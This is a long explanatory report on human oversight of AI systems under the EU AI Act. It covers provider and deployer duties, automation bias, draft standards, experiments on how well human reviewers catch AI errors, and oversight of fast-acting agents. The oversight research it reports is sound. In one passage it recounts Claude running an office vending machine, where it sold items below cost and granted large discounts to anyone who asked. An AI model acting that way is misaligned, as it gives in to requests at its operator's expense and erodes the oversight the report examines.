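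The wording may be weak because psychologists do not yet know enough about what causes automation bias, or how to reduce it, for lawmakers to demand a result. Another possible reason is that the Act builds on product safety law, which places most duties on whoever makes the product. A software company controls the interface and the instructions, but not how tired the caseworkers are or how many files they get. This is a fair reason not to make the provider guarantee that nobody over-relies on the score, but it does not explain why Article 26 never mentions automation bias, since the deployer controls the workload.

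Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a matter of notification, which a paragraph in the manual would satisfy. They argue that the measures have to make bias less likely, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They also think deployers have a duty to raise awareness, since "competence" and "training" in Article 26 should be read together with Article 14. Both arguments are plausible, but no court has endorsed them, and a provider could reply that lawmakers would have explicitly required prevention if they had wanted it.

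Stronger measures against automation bias also have a drawback. If the software constantly warned caseworkers that its scores might be wrong, they might start to ignore accurate ones. An honest claimant with a deservedly low score could then lose her benefit because a caseworker trusted a hunch instead. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's focus on automation bias might reflect a choice to tolerate human error as long as power does not shift to machines. That would be a coherent policy, but the lawmakers did not state it.

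The awareness duty also does not cover every system that could cause automation bias. A system that is exempt from the high-risk class because it only prepares a human assessment may still heavily influence that assessment. Providers judge for themselves whether they qualify for this exemption, and Laux and Ruschemeier propose requiring them to consider automation bias before they claim it. The fraud score is not exempt, but a tool that summarised each claimant's file without profiling anyone might be.

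### Who answers when oversight fails

The Act places duties on both the provider and the deployer, and authorities can fine a provider that breaches Article 14, but it is hard to establish which of them failed. Suppose the supervisor did not notice for six months that the software gave high scores to people who missed appointments through illness. If his screen could not show the pattern, the provider is more likely to be at fault. If it could, but he also had four other systems to watch, the agency failed to support him. In practice, the screen may have shown the pattern badly and he may also have had too little time, and Laux and Ruschemeier find no clear way to divide responsibility between the two articles.

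Automation bias is also difficult to prove. One wrong refusal is seldom enough, since the caseworker may have misread the doctor's letter. Four hundred refusals made in fifteen seconds each would be much better evidence. Re-creating the office as an experiment would usually cost too much, so Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine time stamps and the information that overseers received. An expert will have little evidence to examine if the agency does not log when a caseworker opened a file and when she decided.

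Neither article makes the supervisor personally liable, but AESIA's guide is less clear about who is responsible. One passage gives final responsibility to the people at the provider and the deployer who are responsible for the system. Another describes final responsibility for a prediction or decision as "inherent to the people who interact with the high-risk system". Read literally, the second passage would make the caseworker take the blame for software she could not check, a position Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The guide has no legal force, and the agency should not follow it on this point.

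### The draft standard on human oversight

A harmonised standard could settle some of these questions for providers. For a long time they expected this to be prEN 18229-1 ("prEN" marks a European draft), which was to cover logging, transparency and human oversight together. AESIA's guide and VDE's summary still refer to it. The standards bodies have since divided the work. According to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), Part 1 is now about logging, and human oversight has its own draft, prEN 18229-3. DIN published the German version, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026 and held a public consultation on it until 7 October.

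The draft's table of contents is already more specific than Article 14. It divides oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. It has separate headings for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, which the Act covers in a single sentence. Other headings cover reaction time, overload and the independence of people who review biometric matches. One heading is "Testing for automation bias", which suggests that the drafters want more than a warning about it in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier wanted the standard to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that providers would have to keep up with new findings.

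The draft is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page by the British standards body BSI. It also covers measures that deployers carry out, but a standard that providers follow has limited effect on whether a deployer has enough staff. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are preparing separate guidance, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). It may be useful, but following it would not create a legal presumption that a provider has complied with the Act.

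The European draft could become a standard fairly quickly. In October 2025, the European standards bodies agreed to let AI drafts skip the final formal vote if the vote at the consultation stage is positive, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). They also asked for small groups of already active experts to finish the drafting. The presumption of compliance begins only once the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission did this for the quality management standard in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

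Faster drafting of standards by fewer people makes it harder for outsiders to influence the result. Outside influence matters more for human oversight than for something like a file format, because somebody has to decide how many mistakes an overseer may miss. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

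### The Spanish guidance

Until the standard is ready, AESIA's guide is one of the more detailed official sources of advice. It came out of a Spanish pilot scheme in which companies and authorities tried out the Act's requirements, and AESIA last revised it in December 2025. One of its two invented examples is close to the benefits agency. Software analyses families' applications for public aid and proposes an amount, and an official has to validate each one. (The other is an insulin pump.)

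For high-risk uses, AESIA usually recommends a human in the loop, even when there are many decisions. It is reluctant to recommend a human on the loop, which it takes to mean intervention after the system has acted, because harm to people's rights may be hard to undo. That concern is reasonable, but Article 14 does not require a person to approve every decision. If an agency that decides payments to families followed the advice without hiring more staff, its officials could end up approving hundreds of proposals a day without reading them. The agency might protect families better by letting software grant the full amount in simple cases, so that officials had time to consider refusals.

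AESIA's most useful suggestion is a "forced error" mode, in which the software deliberately produces some wrong outputs in a test environment to check whether people notice. For example, it might propose an amount that does not fit a family's income and needs, and the official should mark the proposal as wrong and enter the right figure. The deployer would run the test before the system goes live and again as training. AESIA would not allow the mode in live use, because a planted error could become a real one.

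### Checklists and tests of overseers

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of showing that oversight complies with Article 14. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has had adequate training and whether there is a stop button. Or researchers could watch overseers at work with the system for a set time and record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly.

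Checklists take little effort, and an auditor can use the same one in many offices. But an office can tick every box and still have overseers who catch no errors. Paperwork can easily become the focus. AESIA's guide, for example, suggests 32 documents and manuals for the technical file, and only one concerns forced errors.

Tests produce better evidence, but they require people who know how to run experiments, and the results may not carry over from one office to another. Nobody has settled how often to repeat them. A software update or the departure of a few experienced caseworkers could invalidate an old result. Small companies may not be able to afford testing. But Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if an organisation can justify it afterwards as the best option available.

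One proposal is to combine checklists and tests, for instance by running a test when a checklist gives an unclear result. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. It would make more sense to choose the method according to the requirement. A checklist and a trial press are enough to verify that a system has a working stop button. Only a test can establish whether someone can interpret a score or resist a bad recommendation, because that depends on how people perform.

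The benefits agency could run a simple version of this test. It could take 200 old claims whose outcomes it is confident about, plant misleading scores in 20, and give all 200 to caseworkers under the usual two-minute limit. If they caught 8 of the 20, the agency could repeat the test with ten minutes for each file. If they then caught 17, that would be a strong argument for giving them more time. Caseworkers who knew about the test would probably be more alert than usual, so they might catch fewer misleading scores in their normal work. The agency still could not tell from the Act whether catching 17 out of 20 was enough.

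### AI agents that act quickly

These tests assume a system that produces one output at a time for a person to judge. An AI agent instead pursues a goal through a long series of actions. The benefits agency might use one to ask employers for payslips, compare bank statements, update files and send letters. If the agent took 3,000 actions an hour, the supervisor could neither read them all nor tell from any single one whether the agent was treating a claimant fairly.

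Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act's approach to oversight is ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. In their view, the Act assumes that a system has clear limits when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each organisation has a distinct role. They begin with an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. Claude found products the staff wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to people who asked. It lost money over the month through a series of small decisions, so an overseer could not have prevented the loss by correcting any single output.

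Their objection is strongest against abilities (c) and (d) in Article 14(4). To override an output, a person has to understand it while there is still time to change it. An agent's harm may become visible only after hundreds of actions, some of which will be hard to reverse. Gardhouse and colleagues also note that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones. Article 14 would not apply to an agent that only booked the agency's meeting rooms.

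A stop function helps less than one might expect. Suppose the provider supplied a control that halted the benefits agent within 35 seconds of an order. If the supervisor needed twenty minutes to realise that something was wrong, the agent would take 1,000 actions before the order and about 29 more before it halted. Stopping it would not recall the letters it had already sent.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) reply in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that people can also exercise oversight by setting limits in advance. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for a research leader. If she approved every reply, she would have little reason to use the agent. If she only reviewed general patterns each month, she might miss a reply that disclosed a colleague's unpublished work. They propose that she write down rules, values and the conditions under which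 the agent must refer a matter to her. Afterwards, she would inspect the records of its work and revise her instructions.

An employee picks up much of what he needs to know from colleagues rather than from his manager's instructions, and the manager can ask him whether he understands why something matters. Baum and colleagues do not think people can rely on either with an AI agent, so they want the important reasons made explicit beforehand. An agency that handles claims, for example, might forbid its agent to suspend a payment and require it to refer any claim that mentions illness to a caseworker.

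Baum and colleagues consider this kind of oversight "arguably in line with Article 14", and the article gives them a fair amount of support. Paragraph 3 requires measures suited to a system's autonomy, and limits on what an agent may do fit that description. Paragraph 1 requires oversight while the system is in use. On their account, rules set before a task can meet this requirement because each task has its own cycle of instruction, action and inspection, so a supervisor who revises the rules every morning is overseeing a system in use. A provider who fixed the limits once, before sale, would have a weaker argument for meeting it.

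Limits set in advance cannot replace the rest of paragraph 4, which also lists the abilities to override and stop the system. Baum and colleagues still need a person to be available, because they want an agent to call for human intervention when it meets a preset condition. The draft standard allows some flexibility, because it has a heading on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The sensible reading is that a provider may rely more on limits when nobody could act in time, but must still supply a working stop function.

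The limits can also fail in ways that are hard to notice. A doctor's letter might say that a claimant was "unable to attend" without mentioning illness, and the agent would then not refer her case to anyone. The agent might also break a rule, or nobody might read its records. Baum and colleagues hold that whoever set the limits must answer morally for the result, even without being at fault, because they could have taken precautions. Their claim is about who owes an explanation and does not settle who should pay a fine. The manager who wrote the agent's rules would have to explain the refusal to the claimant, even if nobody at the agency had foreseen a letter like hers.

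## Whether human overseers catch the errors of AI systems

A person who reviews an AI system's decisions can correct its mistakes but can also overturn correct decisions. Whether the review helps depends on how often the reviewer does each and on how many mistakes the system made.

Suppose the benefits agency uses software to decide 10,000 claims, and the software gets 5% of them, or 500, wrong. A caseworker reviews every decision. She corrects 60% of the errors, which leaves 200, but she also wrongly overturns 10% of the 9,500 correct decisions, which adds 950. The agency ends up with 1,150 wrong decisions instead of 500, even though she caught most of the software's errors.

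### The break-even rule

Let *e* be the software's error rate, *h* the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer overturns (her hit rate), and *f* the share of correct decisions that she overturns (her false-alarm rate). If a decision can go only two ways, such as paying or refusing a claim, overturning a wrong one always makes it right. For each decision she reviews, she therefore removes *e* × *h* errors on average and adds (1 − *e*) × *f*. Review reduces errors only if

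*e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Dividing both sides by *e* × *f* gives the break-even rule:

*h* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*

At an error rate of 5%, the right-hand side is 0.95 / 0.05, or 19, so the caseworker has to be 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a correct one. She is only 6 times as likely.

| Software's error rate | Ratio *h*/*f* needed to break even | Break-even false-alarm rate for a reviewer who catches 60% of errors |
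|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 15% |
| 10% | 9 | 6.7% |
| 5% | 19 | 3.2% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.6% |

A reviewer who reduces errors can start to add them as the software improves, even if her own skill stays the same. If the software got 20% of claims wrong, the caseworker would reduce the number of errors from 2,000 to 1,600. If an update cut the software's error rate to 5%, her review would more than double the number of errors.

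The rule treats all errors as equally bad, but often they aren't. When they differ, the required ratio should be multiplied by the harm of a new error divided by the harm of the error corrected. Suppose the agency considers it ten times as bad to refuse an eligible claimant as to pay an ineligible one. If the caseworker reviews only refusals, each correction prevents the worse mistake and each false alarm causes the lesser one. With 5% of refusals wrong, the required ratio falls from 19 to 1.9, so her ratio of 6 is more than enough. If she reviews approvals with the same error rate, the required ratio rises to 190, and she would do better to leave them alone.

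The agency could also send her only the claims that the software is likely to get wrong. Suppose 200 of the 500 errors fall among 500 unusual claims, such as those from people with several small jobs. The error rate in this group is 40%, so the required ratio is only 1.5. If she reviews only these claims and is as accurate on them as on the others, she corrects 120 errors and creates 30, which cuts the total from 500 to 410. This works only if the agency can tell in advance which claims are doubtful.

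The rule overstates the value of human review because it ignores the cost of reviewers' time and assumes that whoever spots a mistake also knows the right answer. When the software calculates an amount of money, for example, a caseworker may correctly reject €430 but replace it with another wrong figure.

### Seeing errors and suspecting them

A reviewer can catch more errors because she has become better at recognising them or simply because she has become more suspicious. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use signal detection theory to separate these explanations. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and response bias is her tendency to report an error given the evidence she sees.

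Researchers often measure sensitivity as *d′* = z(*h*) − z(*f*), where z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. For the caseworker, the two positions are about 0.25 and −1.28, so her *d′* is about 1.5. The other quantity is her criterion, which *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) defines as how much evidence of a problem an overseer requires before rejecting an output. If she becomes more suspicious, she requires less evidence, so her hit rate and false-alarm rate both rise while *d′* stays the same.

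With so few errors to find, the caseworker is far too suspicious. If her ability to tell wrong decisions from right ones stayed the same and the usual bell-curve model held, she would leave the fewest errors by overturning decisions only on very strong evidence. She would then catch about 12% of the software's mistakes and wrongly overturn 0.4% of its correct decisions. That would correct about 62 errors and create about 34, leaving 472 errors in total.

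This is a small gain for reviewing 10,000 claims, and telling her to be more or less careful cannot increase it. The agency would have to make her better at telling right decisions from wrong ones, perhaps by giving her a doctor's letter that the software never received.

Langer and colleagues also apply the theory to unfair outputs, but somebody must first choose a standard of fairness.

### Experiments before 2025

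In 2023 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would stop software from discriminating. The study, reported by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, began with 528 people in Italy and Germany who played applicants. The applicants did a task that represented a job, adding up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much of it to pay back.

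The researchers used these results to train software that predicted who would make a good employee or borrower. The "generic" version used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The "fair" version did not use either characteristic. Then 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third worked without recommendations, a third saw recommendations from the fair software, and a third saw those from the generic software. The screen showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had performed well.

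The professionals were as likely to follow the generic software, which discriminated, as the fair software, although the researchers had told them that relying on the generic software might lead them to discriminate. Professionals favoured women when they worked alone, neither gender when they used the fair software, and men when they used the generic software. The fair software did not reduce bias based on nationality.

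However, the professionals often rejected the software's advice. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either version, but on average they earned no more than the people without software. In terms of the break-even rule, they let bad advice influence them and also rejected much advice that would have earned them more.

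The experiment is weaker evidence about overseers whose job is to prevent discrimination. Participants earned money for choosing good performers, and the generic software predicted performance slightly better than the fair version. So a professional who ignored the warning was following her incentives. But real recruiters have similar incentives, and professionals in follow-up interviews and workshops put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

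The EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The first claim seems right, because removing gender from the software did more for equal treatment of men and women than having a professional make the final choice.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well the two did together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

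Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in units of the typical spread between results. A *g* of 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

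People usually did better with AI than without it, but when the AI alone did better than people alone, adding people usually made its results worse. One experiment in the collection used the same interface for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%.

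In the hotel study, the AI's error rate was 27%, so the break-even ratio was only 2.7, but the participants still fell short of it. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it.

Suppose a reviewer judges each claim independently, is right 80% of the time, and overrides the software whenever she disagrees. If she is equally reliable on the claims it gets right and the claims it gets wrong, she overrides 80% of its wrong claims (her hit rate) and 20% of its right ones (her false-alarm rate), a ratio of 4. When the software is right 90% of the time, overriding it improves accuracy only if that ratio is above 9. Always preferring her own answer therefore lowers accuracy from 90% to 80%. To improve on the software, she must be able to tell when she is likely to be right in a disagreement.

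Results varied widely between the experiments behind these averages, and Vaccaro and colleagues could explain only some of the variation. The participants included students and people doing online piecework as well as doctors, and the tasks may not resemble work in real offices. The right comparison depends on what an organisation is allowed to do. If the law requires the benefits agency to have a person decide, the relevant figure is how much better people did with AI than alone, and that gain was substantial.

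### Oversight of newer systems

The software in both studies was far less capable than current AI. The Joint Research Centre used a classic machine-learning model trained on 528 people, and the experiments in the meta-analysis are more than three years old. Better systems raise the break-even ratio, and the errors they make may be harder to recognise.

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an essay for general readers by researchers in the field, reviews more recent work. People struggle to tell accurate outputs from inaccurate ones, especially as systems become more advanced, and chatbots can make a wrong answer sound persuasive. The essay draws partly on a 2025 paper by Rieger and colleagues about why highly reliable decision aids often produce disappointing results when people use them. It concludes that human involvement tends to make AI-based decisions less accurate where the AI is better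 than people.

The essay does, however, cite a 2020 study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, in which people made decisions while seeing erroneous scores, as a promising example of oversight that reduced risk. It also cites medical imaging research by Gaube and colleagues, who found that relying too little on AI did more harm than relying on it too much. This is to be expected under the break-even rule when a system is usually right, because there are many more correct outputs to reject than wrong ones to accept.

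Experiments with people overseeing current language models would be better evidence than extrapolation from older software. *Beyond Accuracy* uses newer technology, but its overseers are language models, which accept or reject a recommendation that comes with a record of the steps behind it. An elaborate record might make mistakes look convincing and so lower an overseer's sensitivity, its ability to tell wrong recommendations from correct ones. It might also make the overseer more suspicious of everything. The paper reports that these records shift the overseers' criterion, which is how readily they reject recommendations in general. If people react similarly, a long explanation could change how often they reject an output without helping them see whether it is wrong.

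### What override rates can show

In real offices, usually nobody knows which decisions were wrong, so researchers and journalists often measure how often officials depart from the software's advice. One of the lowest published rates comes from Poland. In 2014 the government introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, using 24 pieces of information about each person. The profile determined what help they could apply for, and people in the third group, many of whom had a chronic illness, a disability or an addiction, could expect little. Clerks in almost 350 job centres could reject the result. Early statistics suggest that they did so in just under 1 case in 100, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

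The clerks mostly lacked time to consider the results in detail. They also feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. Few of them can have thought the software was right 99% of the time, because 80% of job centres said the system needed changing and 44% called it useless in their daily work. Poland's audit office found that it could lead to discrimination. The Constitutional Court ruled against the system in 2018 because the government, rather than parliament, had decided what data the system could use. The government then decided to scrap it by December 2019.

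What the clerks said and how they worked give good reason to think that oversight failed in this case. The override rate alone would not have been enough, because it combines correct overrides with mistaken ones. Suppose 500 of the benefits agency's 10,000 decisions were wrong and caseworkers overturned 100 decisions. If all 100 overrides were correct, 400 errors would remain, but if all were mistaken, there would be 600. The override rate would be 1% in both cases. In general, it is *e* × *h* + (1 − *e*) × *f*, where *e* is the share of decisions that are wrong, *h* is the share of wrong decisions that are overturned, and *f* is the share of correct decisions that are overturned.

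A low override rate can even be a sign of good judgement. The caseworker who left 472 errors by demanding strong evidence would overturn about 97 decisions in 10,000, also just under 1 in 100. The one who left 1,150 errors would overturn 1,250, three-quarters of them wrongly. An inspector who judged the two by how often they disagreed with the software would prefer the one who left more errors.

A low override rate limits how many errors caseworkers can have corrected by overriding the software. If 5% of its decisions are wrong and caseworkers overturn 1% of all decisions, they can have corrected at most a fifth of the errors this way. But they may have influenced the results in other ways. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, used interviews, documents and statistics to study the Polish clerks. They found that staff critical of the algorithm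 were reluctant to override it, but sometimes worked around it without openly correcting it.

The design of the interview made this possible. A clerk asked, for instance, what mainly prevented a person from returning to work, then matched the answer to one of 22 options. Choosing a different option could change the profile before there was any result to override. In the statistics, this would count as agreement with the software, although the clerk had used her own judgement.

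Human overseers also commonly agree with the system in Catalonia, where prison staff use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. Professionals interview prisoners at least every six months and enter their assessments, and the program rates the risk as low, medium or high. It uses 43 risk factors, such as education and history of violence, and by 2022 it affected about 7,700 people, as Euronews (2024) reported from an audit. The professionals can reject the program's result, but their evaluation seems to match it in the great majority of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*.

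This could be automation bias, but there are two other plausible explanations. The program calculates the risk from the professionals' own assessments, so one who considers a prisoner dangerous may already have entered answers that produce a high score. The tool may also be reasonably good. ICREA's *Carlos Castillo Ocaranza*, a profile of a computer scientist who has studied the tool, reports that it is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient.

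An override may also have less effect than the figures suggest. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) mentions reports of several cases in which a team lowered a high RisCanvi score and gave reasons, but prosecutors cited the original score in parole proceedings to oppose release. The prisoner still had to argue against a score the team had rejected. The benefits agency would have the same problem if its fraud investigators could see scores that a caseworker had overruled.

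Better measures use cases where the correct decision is known. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025), a report on a meeting of specialists from several disciplines, suggests measuring how well overseers detect and override wrong outputs, and tracking their performance over time. The EDPS likewise defines effective oversight by its "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". An agency can plant errors in old claims. It can also have an experienced team decide a random sample of claims thoroughly and compare those decisions with the reviewers' decisions. Both methods have to count the correct decisions that reviewers wrongly overturn as well as the errors they catch.

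### Whether overseers lose their skills

Even a good overseer may get worse once a system does most of the work, as Bainbridge argued about operators of automated plants. The most prominent evidence that this happens with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can develop into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres then used the AI on some days but not on others.

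The study compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those performed without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, so they presumably did not lack skill to begin with.

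AI may not have caused the whole decline. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which gave the centres room for more patients from their waiting lists. Their examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this a major concern. She also points out that nobody reported how long the doctors spent looking while withdrawing the instrument. If the doctors hurried because they had more patients, they would have found fewer adenomas with or without AI.

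The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063. This is somewhat reassuring about the most dangerous growths, but they were too rare for the study to rule out a moderate decline in detection.

A later Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

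| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Inexperienced doctors did better while they had the AI. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the beginning. Some of the inexperienced doctors performed very few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change. They had also gained experience by then, which might have offset some loss of skill.

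The two studies do not necessarily conflict. When the researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. If so, the loss matters most in offices where people switch between working with AI and without it. The Polish centres had regular days without AI and detection apparently still fell, so the benefits agency should not assume that one day a week without fraud scores would maintain its caseworkers' skills.

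AI may also help people learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with it later performed better on their own, but the study followed only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the study by Budzyń and colleagues. All of these studies measured how well doctors find growths without help. A caseworker's task is slightly different, because she has to notice the software's errors with its answer in front of her.

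### What has improved oversight in tests

Explanations, a popular remedy, have not worked on average. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw how each characteristic affected a grade, yet they followed discriminatory advice as readily as fair advice. Vaccaro and colleagues' finding is an average over many experiments, so a particular explanation could still help. For example, the agency might reasonably show caseworkers that three missed appointments raised a score, because they can check whether illness was the cause. It should test whether this makes them more accurate before relying on it.

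Sterz and colleagues report that training overseers and showing them confidence scores have both had inconsistent effects. Telling people about a problem may not be enough either. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a warning about discrimination did not make professionals less willing to follow the generic software. This casts some doubt on Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act, which requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. However, the experiment did not directly test that duty, because the warning concerned discrimination rather than automation bias.

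Giving the professionals the feedback they asked for seems more promising than warning them again. A caseworker who never learns which of her overrides were right cannot tell whether she is too suspicious of the system. Feedback could at least correct how readily she overrides it, and might also help her distinguish its errors from its correct outputs if it showed her the errors she had missed.

There is a strong case for lower workloads. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube and colleagues, 2026), a framework for designing oversight, lists too little time, poor interfaces and lapses of attention among the reasons people miss signs of an error. The Polish clerks' lack of time fits this account. But a framework and a description of one service do not show how much extra time would help, or whether caseworkers would use it to read the doctor's letter or to find new reasons for overturning correct decisions.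 An agency can find out only by varying the time limit and counting both the wrong decisions that caseworkers miss and the correct ones they overturn.

Another proposal is to have people form their own judgement before they see the software's answer. Budzyń and colleagues suggest research on cognitive forcing, a related set of methods that make people think for themselves before they accept a system's advice. If the caseworker judges first, the agency can see how often she and the software disagree, but not who is right. If she then always keeps her own view, the results will be only as accurate as her judgement.

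An agency can handle disagreements by requiring a second opinion. Suppose the caseworker who catches 60% of errors and wrongly objects to 10% of correct decisions can flag a decision but not overturn it. She flags 300 wrong decisions and 950 correct ones. A colleague with the same rates then reviews these 1,250 claims without knowing what the software or the caseworker concluded, and the agency overturns a decision only if both object. Together they correct 180 errors and create 95, so the total number of errors falls from 500 to 415.

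Either caseworker acting alone would have more than doubled the errors. Requiring both to agree lowers the hit rate to 36% and the false-alarm rate to 1%, a ratio of 36 to 1. This calculation assumes that their mistakes are independent. Two caseworkers with the same training may well misjudge the same difficult claims, in which case the gain would be smaller or disappear.

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* cites a 2025 study by Portela and colleagues as evidence that assessments of the risk of reoffending are most accurate when professionals follow a structured approach but can still overrule the model. This is encouraging for systems like RisCanvi, where trained people know the prisoner and have time for an interview, but less relevant to a caseworker with two minutes for each file.

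Vaccaro and colleagues suggest giving the AI only the parts of a task at which it is clearly better than people, rather than asking people to check a complete decision. In the benefits agency, software could add up income from bank statements while a caseworker decided whether a payment from a claimant's brother was a gift or a loan. Only 3 of the 106 experiments divided the work in advance this way. Their average result was positive, at *g* = 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the arrangement could help a good deal or do harm.

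## Whether EU policy repeats the assumptions of the Fitts list

EU law relies on people to correct AI systems, although experiments show that they often fail to. One explanation, which Koulu (2020) argues for in *Human Control over Automation*, is that European policy-makers adopted an old view of people and machines and overlooked the research that later undermined it. Koulu, a legal scholar at the University of Helsinki, published the article a year before the Commission proposed the AI Act. The timing mattered to her because once human oversight becomes a legal concept, lawyers argue about how to apply it and seldom ask whether it works.

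### Koulu's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Early research on human factors, above all the Fitts list, separated the tasks of people from those of machines according to what each did better.
2. Later research showed that people are poor supervisors of automated systems.
3. EU policy documents on AI recommend human control without taking that later research into account.
4. The documents therefore bring back the old opposition between human and machine.

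Koulu adds that the division of work between humans and machines in the early research was never purely technical. She cites David Mindell's history of the Apollo programme, in which keeping astronauts visibly at the controls was partly a political choice. It was meant to show that a skilled, self-reliant American still mattered, in contrast to the supposedly over-automated Soviet programme. Her account of the limits of supervision relies on Bainbridge, research into boredom and automation bias, and the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow argued that accidents are unavoidable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, which would mean that no arrangement of operators and controls can prevent them all.

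Koulu read three documents closely: the Commission's strategy *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* from spring 2018, the expert group's ethics guidelines of April 2019, and the Commission's policy paper of the same month. The policy paper repeats the guidelines on oversight almost word for word, so it adds little independent evidence.

Her method comes from Carol Bacchi, who calls it "What's the Problem Represented to Be?". The analyst starts with the solution a document proposes and works backwards to the problem it presupposes. For example, a ministry that responds to unemployment with training courses has treated unemployment as a lack of skills, perhaps without noticing. The analyst also looks for what the document leaves out, and examines her own assumptions in the same way.

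Koulu found that the documents describe AI as something that acts by itself and hardly mention the developers who build it or the organisations that use it. In her account, they present AI as a threat to human autonomy and human oversight as the remedy. She found no discussion of whether overseers can do the job, when they should intervene or what expertise they need.

Koulu's criticism is largely fair, but she goes too far when she concludes that the proposal treats human control as all that ethical AI needs. The guidelines have seven requirements, and oversight is only part of one. They also include a checklist for practitioners, which Koulu herself describes, with questions about who the overseer is, when the overseer can intervene and whether there is a stop button. A policy document's omissions are also weak evidence of what its writers knew. The experts may have read Bainbridge and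 decided not to discuss her work in a text for companies and officials.

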